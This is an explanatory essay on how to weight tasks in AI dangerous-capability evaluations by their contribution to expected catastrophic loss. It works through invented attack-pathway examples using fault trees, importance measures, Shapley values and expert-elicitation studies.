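# Weighting AI capability tests by their contribution to catastrophic risk

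## How a causal model of harm can assign weights to test tasks

Companies and government institutes test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that someone could use to cause serious harm, such as finding flaws in software. A test usually contains many tasks. The testers record whether the system succeeds at each one and often report a single overall figure, such as the share of tasks solved. That figure depends on how much weight the testers choose to give each task.

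Scoring a test by the share of tasks solved gives every task equal weight. Suppose a test of help with cyberattacks has 20 tasks, of which fifteen cover work that attackers already do well without AI and five cover the stage that usually defeats them. A system that solves only the five scores 25%, compared with 75% for one that solves only the fifteen, yet it may add far more to the danger because it removes the obstacle that was stopping attacks. Equal weighting is also not neutral, since the fifteen tasks make up three quarters of the score only because somebody wrote that many, perhaps because they were easy to write and mark.

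An analyst can instead derive the weights from a model of how the harm would come about. The analyst lists the routes from an AI capability to a large-scale harm, breaks each route into steps, and estimates how much AI changes the chance of success at each step. The analyst then uses these estimates to calculate how much AI adds to the expected harm, divides that amount among the steps, and divides each step's share among the tasks that test it. The weight of each task or group of tasks is its share of the overall capability score. If one step accounts for 60% of the added expected harm and four tasks test it equally well, each of the four gets a weight of 15%.

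### From capability to expected loss

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. A capability is something an AI system can do. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is damage, which analysts measure in deaths, injuries or money. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats model capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. The same knowledge of biology, for example, can serve medical research or a weapons programme. Chin concedes that distinguishing hazards from the other factors behind a harm is partly subjective.

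A test task's weight should depend on the distance between the capability it measures and the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves, since the harm also depends on who uses the system, what they want, and how well the target can defend itself. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a capability to a defined large-scale harm. A step is any event in the pathway that can succeed or fail, such as gaining access to a network.

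Expected loss puts a number on a pathway. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the product of three quantities: how often someone sets the sequence in motion, the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, and the size of the harm that results. Adding up over all the pathways gives:

expected loss per year = sum over pathways of (attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success)

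Expected loss is an average over many imagined years. A pathway with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss has an expected loss of $1 billion a year, even though it costs nothing in nearly every year.

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI further split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. AI can therefore raise expected loss by making a step easier, drawing in people who could not have attacked before, letting each attacker try more often, or making a successful attack more damaging.

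To find how much of the loss is due to AI, the analyst needs a baseline, the estimated risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. Uplift is the change from that baseline in a step's success, the number of attempts or the expected loss. The fifteen easy tasks in the cyberattack test deserve little weight because attackers already succeed at them almost every time without AI, so AI can add little. Baselines are becoming harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues expect that attackers will use AI in their work in ways outsiders cannot see, and that researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people and comparing their performance with and without AI.

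The test must still be linked to the risk model. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy, usually a benchmark result, from which an analyst estimates a quantity in the model. Murray and colleagues ask experts to judge how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step using an AI system with a given benchmark result. The estimates depend heavily on these judgements. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmark results good evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence of how likely or how damaging its use would be.

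### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

An analyst also needs a way to record how the steps combine. People who model AI risk have borrowed several diagrams that engineers developed for this purpose.

A fault tree begins with the unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works backward to its causes. Two kinds of gate connect the causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) illustrates the AND gate with a plant that has two diesel generators and a battery, and loses its on-site direct-current power only if all three fail. Its example of an OR gate is a valve stuck closed, which can result from a hardware fault, a human error or a test. If the inputs are independent, the output probability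 of an AND gate is the product of the input probabilities, and that of an OR gate is roughly their sum when each is small.

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. Vesely and colleagues describe a reactor that receives water through one valve, fed by two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. The flow stops if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail, so the tree has two minimal cut sets, one containing the valve failure and the other containing both pump failures.

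Some invented probabilities show how this affects the weights. Suppose the valve fails once in 1,000 demands and each pump fails once in 100, all independently. Both pumps then fail together once in 10,000 demands, so the valve causes about ten elevenths of the system's failures. An inspector who gave the three parts equal attention would spend two thirds of the effort on the pumps. An inspector who looked only at failure rates would spend an even larger share on them, since each pump is ten times as likely to fail as the valve. Both would give the valve too little attention because they ignore how the parts are connected.

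Security analysts model an attack with an attack tree, which uses the same gates and arithmetic as a fault tree but describes success instead of failure. The top event is the attacker's success, and the basic events are the things the attacker has to get right.

Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers a single top event and only the causes that the analyst judged credible. In their example, a designer considers only events with a probability of about one in 1,000 and adds a backup for each, which lowers the calculated risk to one in a million. If the designer left out events with a probability of one in 10,000, those events now dominate the risk, and the system is a hundred times less safe than calculated. Omissions can distort task weights in the same way, because a capability that matters only on a missing pathway gets no weight.

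An event tree runs forward from an initiating event and branches at each point where something can go well or badly. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails in one of ten such cases. Following the bad branch each time gives a release of radiation once in a million years. The tree also shows less serious endings, such as a broken pipe with working emergency cooling, and how often to expect them. Analysts often combine the two kinds of tree, using a fault tree to find the probability at one branch of an event tree.

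A Bayesian network can represent causes that several steps have in common. Each node is a variable, arrows run from causes to effects, and every node has a table of its probabilities given the state of its causes. Suppose half of all attacking groups are skilled. A skilled group succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time, independently, and an unskilled group 10% of the time. The chance that a randomly chosen group succeeds at both steps is 41%. An analyst who treated the steps as unrelated would multiply the average 50% chance for each step and get 25%, which is too low because skill helps with both. An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. Once a group has succeeded at both steps, the chance that it is skilled rises from 50% to about 99%. New evidence, such as a benchmark result or a reported incident, can be used in the same way.

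Jackson and colleagues point out that the probability tables in a Bayesian network can grow exponentially with the number of causes. For example, a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries, and for AI risk most of them would have to come from expert judgement. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent defenders who improve after each attack. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

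The practice of putting numbers on such diagrams goes back largely to the *Reactor Safety Study*. In March 1972 an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power in the United States, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor. The commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was, but none had ever happened. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Rasmussen proposed to calculate probabilities for a vast number of chains of component failures and add them up. The study took three years, cost $3 million and came out in October 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls it the first full-scope use of what engineers now call probabilistic risk assessment.

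Its reception was mixed. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC's short history of the project, the team had little data and uncertain results, but its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with unwarranted confidence. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the methodology, though not the whole study, and urged the NRC to use fault trees and event trees more widely. Vesely and colleagues wrote their handbook in response.

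The method fits AI less well. Reactor engineers could list the components and most of the ways each could fail, but Jackson and colleagues stress that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where nobody can write such a list in advance.

### What regulators ask for and what developers measure

The European Union has made risk modelling part of its regime for the most advanced AI models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The glossary in the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a large-scale risk from a model could materialise. The code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: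 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text of the code's measures. Signatories commit to writing scenarios for each risk, using them to model the risk, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. When signatories decide whether one of the four named risks is acceptable, they must use tiers based on model capabilities, and may also use risk estimates. They therefore need a way to relate their estimates of harm to the capability tiers. The code requires "state of the art" modelling methods but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, does not define them.

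Developers' own policies also concentrate on capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company must add safety measures, from a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might cap the percentage-point rise in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Aviation has long had such rules. US regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had set capability thresholds but no clear risk thresholds. Murray and colleagues reported much the same in 2025, and in September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

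The main argument for risk thresholds is that they give different risks a common unit. A company that measures cyber risk and biological risk in expected deaths or dollars can hold both to the same standard, while one that sets capability thresholds by intuition may tolerate ten times as much danger in one field as in another without noticing. But Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, that a risk threshold may tempt companies to produce low estimates, and that someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for which benefits. They therefore recommend that a company choose a risk threshold, model the pathways to harm, use the model to find the capability level at which the risk would cross the threshold, and then rely mainly on that level for its decisions.

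Weighted tests would add one stage to this route. A company that defines a capability level as a score on a test with many tasks has to decide how to combine the tasks into the score, and that choice affects which systems reach the level. If the weights are unrelated to the risk model, a system can gain the ability that matters most without reaching the level, or reach it by improving at things attackers never found hard.

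Published work seldom assigns weights to tests. Most of it identifies which part of an attack AI helps with most, or which variable most increases the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues come close to weighting when they propose using risk models to choose evaluations, based on where the largest uncertainties lie and where more testing would have the greatest effect. This criterion differs from contribution to harm, because a step can add a great deal to expected loss and still need no further tests if its effect is already well understood. In December 2025 SaferAI applied the method to cyberattacks and produced results for individual attack steps that someone could convert into weights.

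### Dividing an increase in risk between two steps

In an invented pathway that illustrates the conversion, attackers make one attempt a year, and a success causes a loss of $100 billion. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete steps A, B and C in that order. The table gives the chance of completing each step once the attackers have reached it, so multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that an attempt succeeds.

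| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Step B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Step C | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three steps | 0.04 | 0.144 |
| Expected loss per year | $4 billion | $14.4 billion |

The fault tree for this model has a single AND gate with three inputs, and its only minimal cut set contains all three steps. An event tree of the same model also shows where attempts end. At baseline, 50% of attempts fail at A, 45% fail at B, 1% fail at C and 4% succeed. With AI, the figures are 40%, 42%, 3.6% and 14.4%. Failures at C more than triple because more attempts reach it, although C is as hard as before. The number of failures at each step is therefore a poor guide to where AI has helped attackers.

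AI adds $10.4 billion a year to the expected loss. None of the increase comes from a change in C, though no attack can succeed without it, so a test meant to track what AI has added so far would divide its weight between A and B. Their shares do not depend on the $100 billion loss from a successful attack. If the loss were $10 billion, the increase would be $1.04 billion and the shares would be the same. An error in the loss figure could therefore make a risk threshold useless without changing the weights within one pathway, but it would affect the weights if the model included a second pathway with a different loss.

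Part of the $10.4 billion increase exists only because both A and B became easier. The probabilities multiply, so an improvement in either step adds more once the other has improved, and the table doesn't show how to divide this shared part between them. Engineers' importance measures and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, treat the shared part differently and can give the same two steps quite different weights.

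## Ways to divide a risk among its causes

Engineers use importance measures to estimate how a risk would change if one component got better or worse. Analysts use the Shapley value to divide a past or forecast change among its causes. Either can supply weights for a capability test, but the weights mean different things. In the three-step example, the Shapley value gives C no share of the $10.4 billion increase, but most importance measures give it some weight because a future system might help with it.

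### What would happen if one step changed

The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum was the first to propose such a measure, in 1968, according to Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019), in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*. It compares two extremes:

Birnbaum importance of a step = probability of the outcome if the step is certain to succeed − probability of the outcome if the step is certain to fail

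The second term is zero in the example, because no attack succeeds if any step fails. If A were certain, an attempt would succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.40 for B and 0.05 for C. These numbers are also slopes, or partial derivatives. At baseline, one extra percentage point on B adds 0.4 of a percentage point to the chance of a successful attack, which adds $400 million a year to the expected loss. An extra point on C adds $50 million a year. This assumes that the other probabilities stay the same, which could be wrong if, for example, AI helped less skilled attackers get past A and they then struggled with B.

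Risk achievement worth is a ratio instead of a difference. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gave one of the early definitions:

risk achievement worth = probability of the outcome if the step is certain to succeed ÷ present probability of the outcome

The values are 2 for A, 10 for B and 1.25 for C. They show how much room for improvement each step has left. Better AI performance at C could raise the risk by at most a quarter through that step alone, whereas making B certain would raise it tenfold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, uses similar reasoning to save its experts time. It does not estimate AI's effect on any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%, for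 which the risk achievement worth cannot exceed about 1.18.

When an attack needs every step to succeed, risk achievement worth and Birnbaum importance give the steps the same relative weights, here 2 : 10 : 1.25. Both measures are highest for the step that attackers are least likely to complete.

Two other common measures cannot rank such steps at all. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that comes from minimal cut sets containing the event. It works well for the reactor with one valve and two pumps, where the valve scores about ten elevenths and each pump about one eleventh. In the attack, the only minimal cut set contains all three steps, so each scores 1. Elasticity, which engineers call criticality importance, is the percentage change in the outcome probability for a 1% change in the step's own probability:

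elasticity = Birnbaum importance × probability of the step ÷ probability of the outcome

For B this is 0.40 × 0.1 ÷ 0.04 = 1, and A and C also come out at 1, because raising any factor in a product by 1% raises the product by 1%. An analyst who turned either measure into weights would therefore give each step a third, which is the equal weighting that the risk model was supposed to replace. This mistake would be easy to make because, according to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, analysts commonly use Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and only occasionally use Birnbaum's measure.

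The literature does not always define importance measures consistently, as Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory*. Risk reduction worth is one example. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, defines it as the risk that would remain if the event could not happen, divided by the present risk, which gives 0 for all three steps. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, define it as 1 ÷ (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance), which gives infinity for all three.

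If nobody has estimated the probabilities, an analyst can still calculate structural importance, which depends only on how the parts connect. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) describes it as the measure to use when the components' reliability is unknown. A matters only when B and C both succeed, which happens in one of the four possible combinations of those two steps. The same is true of B and C, so the three steps tie again. Giving required steps different weights therefore takes probability estimates.

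Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, built the size of the changes into the definition. Their differential importance measure is the share of a small change in risk that comes from one input:

differential importance of a step = (Birnbaum importance × change in the step's probability) ÷ (sum of the same product over all steps)

The shares add up to 100%, and a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. This is convenient for weighting groups of tasks, because Birnbaum importance and elasticity are not defined for groups.

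The analyst has to decide what changes to assume, though, and the shares depend heavily on that choice. If every probability rises by the same number of percentage points, the shares are proportional to Birnbaum importance, and B gets about 75%. If every probability rises by the same proportion, the shares are proportional to elasticity, and B gets a third. Neither assumption is neutral, because one percentage point is a 10% improvement for B but only 1.25% for C. Percentage points also don't apply to the number of attempts, and Borgonovo points out that one cannot compare the Birnbaum importance of a frequency with that of a probability, because the units differ.

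A third option is to use the changes AI has actually made, which are 10 percentage points for A, 20 for B and none for C.

| Measure at baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Risk achievement worth | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elasticity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differential importance, equal changes in percentage points | 15.1% | 75.5% | 9.4% |
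| Differential importance, equal relative changes | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Differential importance, actual changes | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% |

Software can calculate such measures for very large fault trees. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that calculates the Birnbaum importance of an event and derives other measures from it. The test collection included fault trees with up to 1,567 basic events. For AI risk, the difficulty is getting the probabilities that these calculations need.

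### Dividing the increase that AI has caused

The last row of the table doesn't quite show how much each step has contributed, because differential importance describes small changes and these changes are large. Improving A alone raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.008, from 0.04 to 0.048, and improving B alone raises it by 0.08. Improving both raises it by 0.104, which is 0.016 more than the sum of the separate increases. This unassigned 0.016, worth $1.6 billion a year, is the interaction between the two improvements. It equals their product times the probability of C, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, so it is zero if either step doesn't improve.

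Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, calculate each cause's individual effect and interaction effect separately, then add them to get its total effect. For A these numbers are 0.008, 0.016 and 0.024, and for B they are 0.08, 0.016 and 0.096. A cause's total effect is the part of the increase that would disappear if that cause returned to its old value. A safeguard that removed all of AI's help with B but none of its help with A would therefore cut the expected loss by $9.6 billion a year. One that did the reverse would cut it by $2.4 billion a year.

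These are the right figures for somebody choosing between the two safeguards, but they don't work as shares of the increase. They add up to $12 billion, which is more than the whole increase of $10.4 billion, because both include the same $1.6 billion.

Interactions account for a smaller share of the increase when the changes are smaller. If A and B each improved by one percentage point, the interaction would make up less than 2% of the increase, compared with 15% for the actual changes. A model with n inputs can have 2ⁿ − 1 individual and joint effects, which is more than a million once n reaches 20. But Borgonovo and Smith's method needs only 2n + 2 runs of the model to get all three numbers for every input. They tried it on a NASA risk model of a lunar mission and found that managers who ignored interactions could concentrate on the wrong components.

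Banks use the same arithmetic for loans. The expected loss on a loan is the amount outstanding at default, times the probability of default, times the fraction of that amount the bank then loses, and the bank adds up these losses over thousands of loans. In *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, Mei and Lin (2026) describe how analysts explain the gap between a forecast and the actual loss. Analysts replace one forecast factor at a time with its actual value and assign each change in the total to the factor just replaced. The assigned amounts add up to the whole gap, but each one depends on the order of replacement. In a simple example, a company forecasts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, and the true figures are $1 and 10 units. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the $22 error to price. Correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12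 to volume, which makes volume look like the bigger problem.

For the attack, A gets 7.7% of the increase if its improvement is added first and 23.1% if it is added second. The ranking stays the same in this case, but A's weight triples, and the analyst can't determine from the attack which order to use.

The Shapley value is a cause's average contribution over all the orders. A contributes 0.008 if it comes first and 0.024 if it comes second, an average of 0.016. B contributes 0.08 or 0.096, an average of 0.088. The shares are 15.4% for A and 84.6% for B, and C gets nothing. With two causes, this method splits the interaction equally between them.

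The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Szajowski and Średnicka connect that theory to reliability engineering by treating components as players and any set of components sufficient to make the system work as a winning coalition. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from a few reasonable requirements. As Mei and Lin list them, the shares must add up to the whole, causes that contribute equally must get equal shares, a cause that never changes anything must get zero, and when two quantities are added, each cause's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) uses nine axioms to derive a unique division of quantities such as the gain on a foreign stock, where a price and an exchange rate multiply just as A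 and B do.

Even so, it is not obvious that A should get half of the joint effect, since AI tripled the chance of completing B but raised the chance of completing A by only a fifth. The requirements do not settle this, because they apply only after the analyst has chosen the quantity to divide. An analyst could divide the logarithm of the expected loss instead of the expected loss itself, satisfy the same requirements, and get different shares.

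### What logarithms gain and what they hide

Murray and colleagues made that choice in the cyber study, whose risk models multiply factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the Shapley value of each step is then simply the logarithm of the ratio by which it improved:

log-scale share of a step = ln(probability with AI ÷ baseline probability) ÷ sum of the same logarithm over all steps

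A's share is ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3.6, or 14.2%, and B's is ln 3 ÷ ln 3.6, or 85.8%. C's share is zero because its ratio is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. If AI makes a step less likely to succeed, the logarithm of its ratio is negative, so Murray and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute values.

On the log scale, the order of the improvements doesn't matter. The improvement in A multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 whether or not B has improved, so there is no need to average over different orders. The shares also don't depend on how finely the analyst divides the attack. Suppose a colleague splits B into two smaller steps, each of which AI has made about 1.73 times as likely to succeed, so that B as a whole is still three times as likely to succeed. A's share then falls from 15.4% to 14.7% on the plain scale but stays at 14.2% on the log scale. This helps anyone setting weights, because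 people could reasonably disagree about where one step ends and the next begins.

The two scales give nearly the same shares in the example, but they would not if one improvement were much larger than the other. If AI doubled the chance of completing A and made B a hundred times as likely, A's share would be 25% on the plain scale and 13% on the log scale. On the plain scale, A's share would be at least a quarter however large the improvement in B, because A is credited with doubling the risk after B's improvement has raised it.

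The log scale hides the absolute size of a change in expected loss. A rise from $4 billion to $14.4 billion looks the same as a rise from $4,000 to $14,400, because both are increases by a factor of 3.6. This does no harm within a single pathway, but total expected loss is a sum over pathways, and the logarithms of the pathways' losses don't add up to the logarithm of the total.

In a second invented pathway, the expected loss rises from $10 million to $100 million a year entirely because AI has improved one step, D, so D's share of that increase is 100%. Averaging the percentages from the two pathways would give D a weight of 50%, more than B. Yet D accounts for $90 million of a total increase of $10.49 billion, which is less than 1%.

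The remedy is to turn the logarithms back into dollars before adding. Mei and Lin do this with a method from energy economics called the logarithmic mean Divisia index. Within each item, which for them is one loan in one month and here would be one pathway, they multiply each cause's logarithm by a conversion factor:

conversion factor = increase in expected loss ÷ increase in the logarithm of expected loss

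The factor for the first pathway is $10.4 billion ÷ ln 3.6, or about $8.12 billion. A then accounts for $1.48 billion and B for $8.92 billion. D accounts for $90 million, so the weights over both pathways are 14.1% for A, 85.0% for B and 0.9% for D.

Shapley values on the plain scale need no conversion, because the values for a sum of pathways are found by adding up the values for each pathway. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a fast way to calculate them for weighted sums of products, even when there are many steps. Expected loss takes this form when every pathway consists of required steps.

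Steps that were impossible without AI cause a different problem for the log scale. If B had a baseline probability of zero, its ratio would be infinite. Mei and Lin replace zeros with a tiny number and advise trying several. In the attack example, a replacement of one in a thousand would give A a share of 3.1%, and one in a million would give it 1.4%. The plain scale needs no replacement and would give A 8.3%. Analysts of catastrophic risk should expect this problem, since some of the outcomes that concern them most have steps that nobody has ever completed.

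### From steps to test tasks

Nobody scores an AI system on step B directly, only on tasks. To find the weight of a task, the analyst follows the effect of a higher score through the model to the expected loss, multiplying the sensitivities along the way. Mathematicians call this the chain rule. For each pathway, the change in expected loss per unit of task score is the sum of three terms:

- attempts × loss per success × the sum over steps of (Birnbaum importance of the step × change in the step's probability per unit of score)
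- probability of success × loss per success × change in attempts per unit of score
- attempts × probability of success × change in loss per success per unit of score

Adding these over all the pathways gives the task's marginal contribution. Its weight is that figure divided by the total for all tasks.

Suppose a test has three groups of tasks, with the baseline as the starting point. The effects in the table are invented, and each is assumed to grow linearly with the score.

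| Task group | Effect of going from a zero to a perfect score | Added expected loss per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's probability rises by 20 percentage points | $1.6 billion | 27% |
| 2 | B's probability rises by 5 percentage points | $2.0 billion | 33% |
| 3 | Attempts rise from 1 to 1.6 a year | $2.4 billion | 40% |

B's Birnbaum importance is five times A's, but group 2 gets only slightly more weight than group 1 because group 2's tasks are much less informative about B than group 1's are about A. Group 3 has the largest weight although it is unrelated to any step, so an analyst who weighted only the steps would have left it out.

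Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgement for the sensitivities in the middle of the chain, and an earlier pilot shows how much these judgements can vary. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises. They told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of completing one stage of an attack without AI. For each task, the experts then estimated the group's chance with an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. The estimates were 30% to 35% with the systems of early 2025, and 40% to 65% with a system that could solve everything in the benchmark.

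A full score therefore adds between 15 and 40 percentage points at this stage, so the contribution calculated for the benchmark could vary by a factor of 2.7 even if there were no doubt about the rest of the model. The experts disagreed even more about single tasks. For the second-easiest task, four experts in one discussion group gave final estimates of 35% to 45%, which is 10 to 20 points above the baseline, while the three in the other gave 27% or 28%, which is only 2 or 3 points above it. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a system that could solve hard exercises. The second thought that success on isolated exercises is weak evidence about real operations, which are messier. As Murray and colleagues note, more exercises of the same kind would not settle this. They recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with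 the task in question.

Weights also magnify small inconsistencies, because they depend on differences between estimates. One expert put the attackers' chance of success at 45% if the AI system could solve the second task, and at 40% if it could also solve the third. The expert thought the third task was more tedious than creative. Taken literally, these estimates give the third task a negative weight, so a system would look safer for having solved it. The pilot involved only seven experts and a two-hour workshop, and the main results exclude two experts who had misread the question. More experts and more time would reduce some of these inconsistencies.

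The chain rule also treats a task score as a cause of risk, when it is only evidence of an ability that might help an attacker. The sensitivity in the formula should therefore be how much a higher score on the task changes the estimate for the step, given the scores on all the other tasks. If a test contains ten near-copies of one exercise, nine of them add almost no information, so the ten should share the weight that one would have had. Estimating each task's effect separately and adding the results would count the same ability ten times.

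### Why the weights do not stay fixed

All of these sensitivities describe the model at one point. Once AI has improved A and B, the Birnbaum importance of A is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, that of B is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and that of C is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Dividing each by the total gives the weights under equal changes in percentage points:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at baseline | 15% | 75% | 9% |
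| Weight once AI has improved A and B | 27% | 53% | 20% |

C's weight has more than doubled because more attackers now get as far as C. At baseline, raising C's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 would have added $0.5 billion a year to the expected loss, and now it would add $1.8 billion. Reactor engineers know this effect from maintenance work. Laitonen and Niemelä observe that changing a component's reliability changes the importance measures that led someone to work on it.

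A developer that set weights at baseline and kept them would therefore give too little attention to C as C became more important. The fixed weights would also understate the total danger. Multiplying the baseline sensitivities by the actual improvements gives an increase of 0.088 in the chance of success, close to the true 0.104. But if AI made A and B certain, the same calculation would give an increase of 0.40 instead of the true 0.76.

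Updating the weights for each new generation of AI systems helps with this, but the deeper problem is that a weighted sum lets strength in one step make up for weakness in another, even when every step is required. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps that nobody can complete without AI, and an AI system makes two of them certain but leaves the third impossible. The risk is zero. A weighted sum is zero for every such system only if each pair of weights adds up to zero, which means all three weights are zero. The sum would then also be zero for a system that makes all three steps certain, even though the risk from that system is not zero.

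A cut-off just below full marks would solve this problem if systems either could or could not do each step, but it fails when ability comes in degrees. Suppose a balanced system gives attackers a 60% chance at each of the three steps, while three lopsided systems each give them 90% at two steps and 20% at the other, with a different weak step for each system. The balanced system is more dangerous because it gives attackers a 21.6% chance of completing all three steps, against 16.2% for each lopsided system. But the average chance at each step across the lopsided systems is about 67%, so under any fixed set of positive weights, at least one of them will score higher than the balanced system.

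For a single pathway, the tester could multiply the estimated step probabilities or, equivalently, add their logarithms with equal weights. This gives the correct ranking at every level of ability, and is equivalent to saying that every required step has an elasticity of 1. With several pathways, the tester has to put the scores through the whole model and add up the losses. Weights then summarize how the model behaves near one point, and the tester should state which point.

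### Importance for uncertainty

The measures above deal only with how much a step contributes to the risk. For uncertainty, SaferAI's cyber study uses Borgonovo's delta. It starts from a probability distribution for the expected loss that reflects everything the analyst is unsure of. The analyst then imagines learning the true value of one input and asks how far the distribution would move:

delta of an input = ½ × average, over the possible values of the input, of the area between the original probability density of the result and its density once the input is known

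Delta is 0 if learning the input would not change the distribution, and the larger the change would be, the larger delta is. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) gives a more general definition that also covers quantities with only a few possible values.

Suppose the analyst knows that AI has raised A to 0.6 and B to 0.3, but thinks C equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0. The expected loss is then either $10.8 billion or $18 billion a year, with an average of $14.4 billion as before. Learning C would show which figure is right. C's delta is 0.5, while A and B have deltas of zero because the analyst already knows their values. If C has had the same value all along, with or without AI, it gets no share of the increase. Weights based on contribution would then go entirely to A and B, although a laboratory deciding what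 to measure next should look only at C. Delta is therefore a better fit than a Shapley value for SaferAI's proposal to choose evaluations by uncertainty.

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per attack. They concluded that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk.

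An analyst can also apply delta to a yes-or-no result, such as whether the expected loss exceeds a risk threshold. With a threshold of $15 billion a year, C's delta is still 0.5, because C's value determines whether the loss exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is $20 billion, C's delta falls to zero, because the loss stays below the threshold whatever C's value is.

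## Weights from detailed attack scenarios

The probabilities in the three-step attack were invented. Weighting a real test requires estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much all of this changes when they use AI. SaferAI's cyber study is one of the first attempts to make these estimates in detail. Its title page lists Malcolm Murray first, but SaferAI's methodology paper cites it as Barrett et al., so it appears in the literature under both names.

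### The case for modelling one kind of attack at a time

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues treat capabilities as "only the source of risk", as Jackson and colleagues do. The same skill may matter a great deal to an amateur but hardly at all to a state agency that already has it. On this view, a test task has a weight only within a particular scenario.

A capability that seems harmless when tested alone can become dangerous in a system that also has another, because an attack may need both. Testers who score each capability separately will miss this, but writing out the whole attack reveals it.

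The argument for using numbers is that words hide disagreement. Two experts can agree that AI will help attackers "significantly" while one expects a small improvement and the other a huge one. If they write 35% and 60% instead, they can see that they disagree and at which step. Numerical predictions can also be checked against outcomes. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and reported losses barely change, the model needs to be revised.

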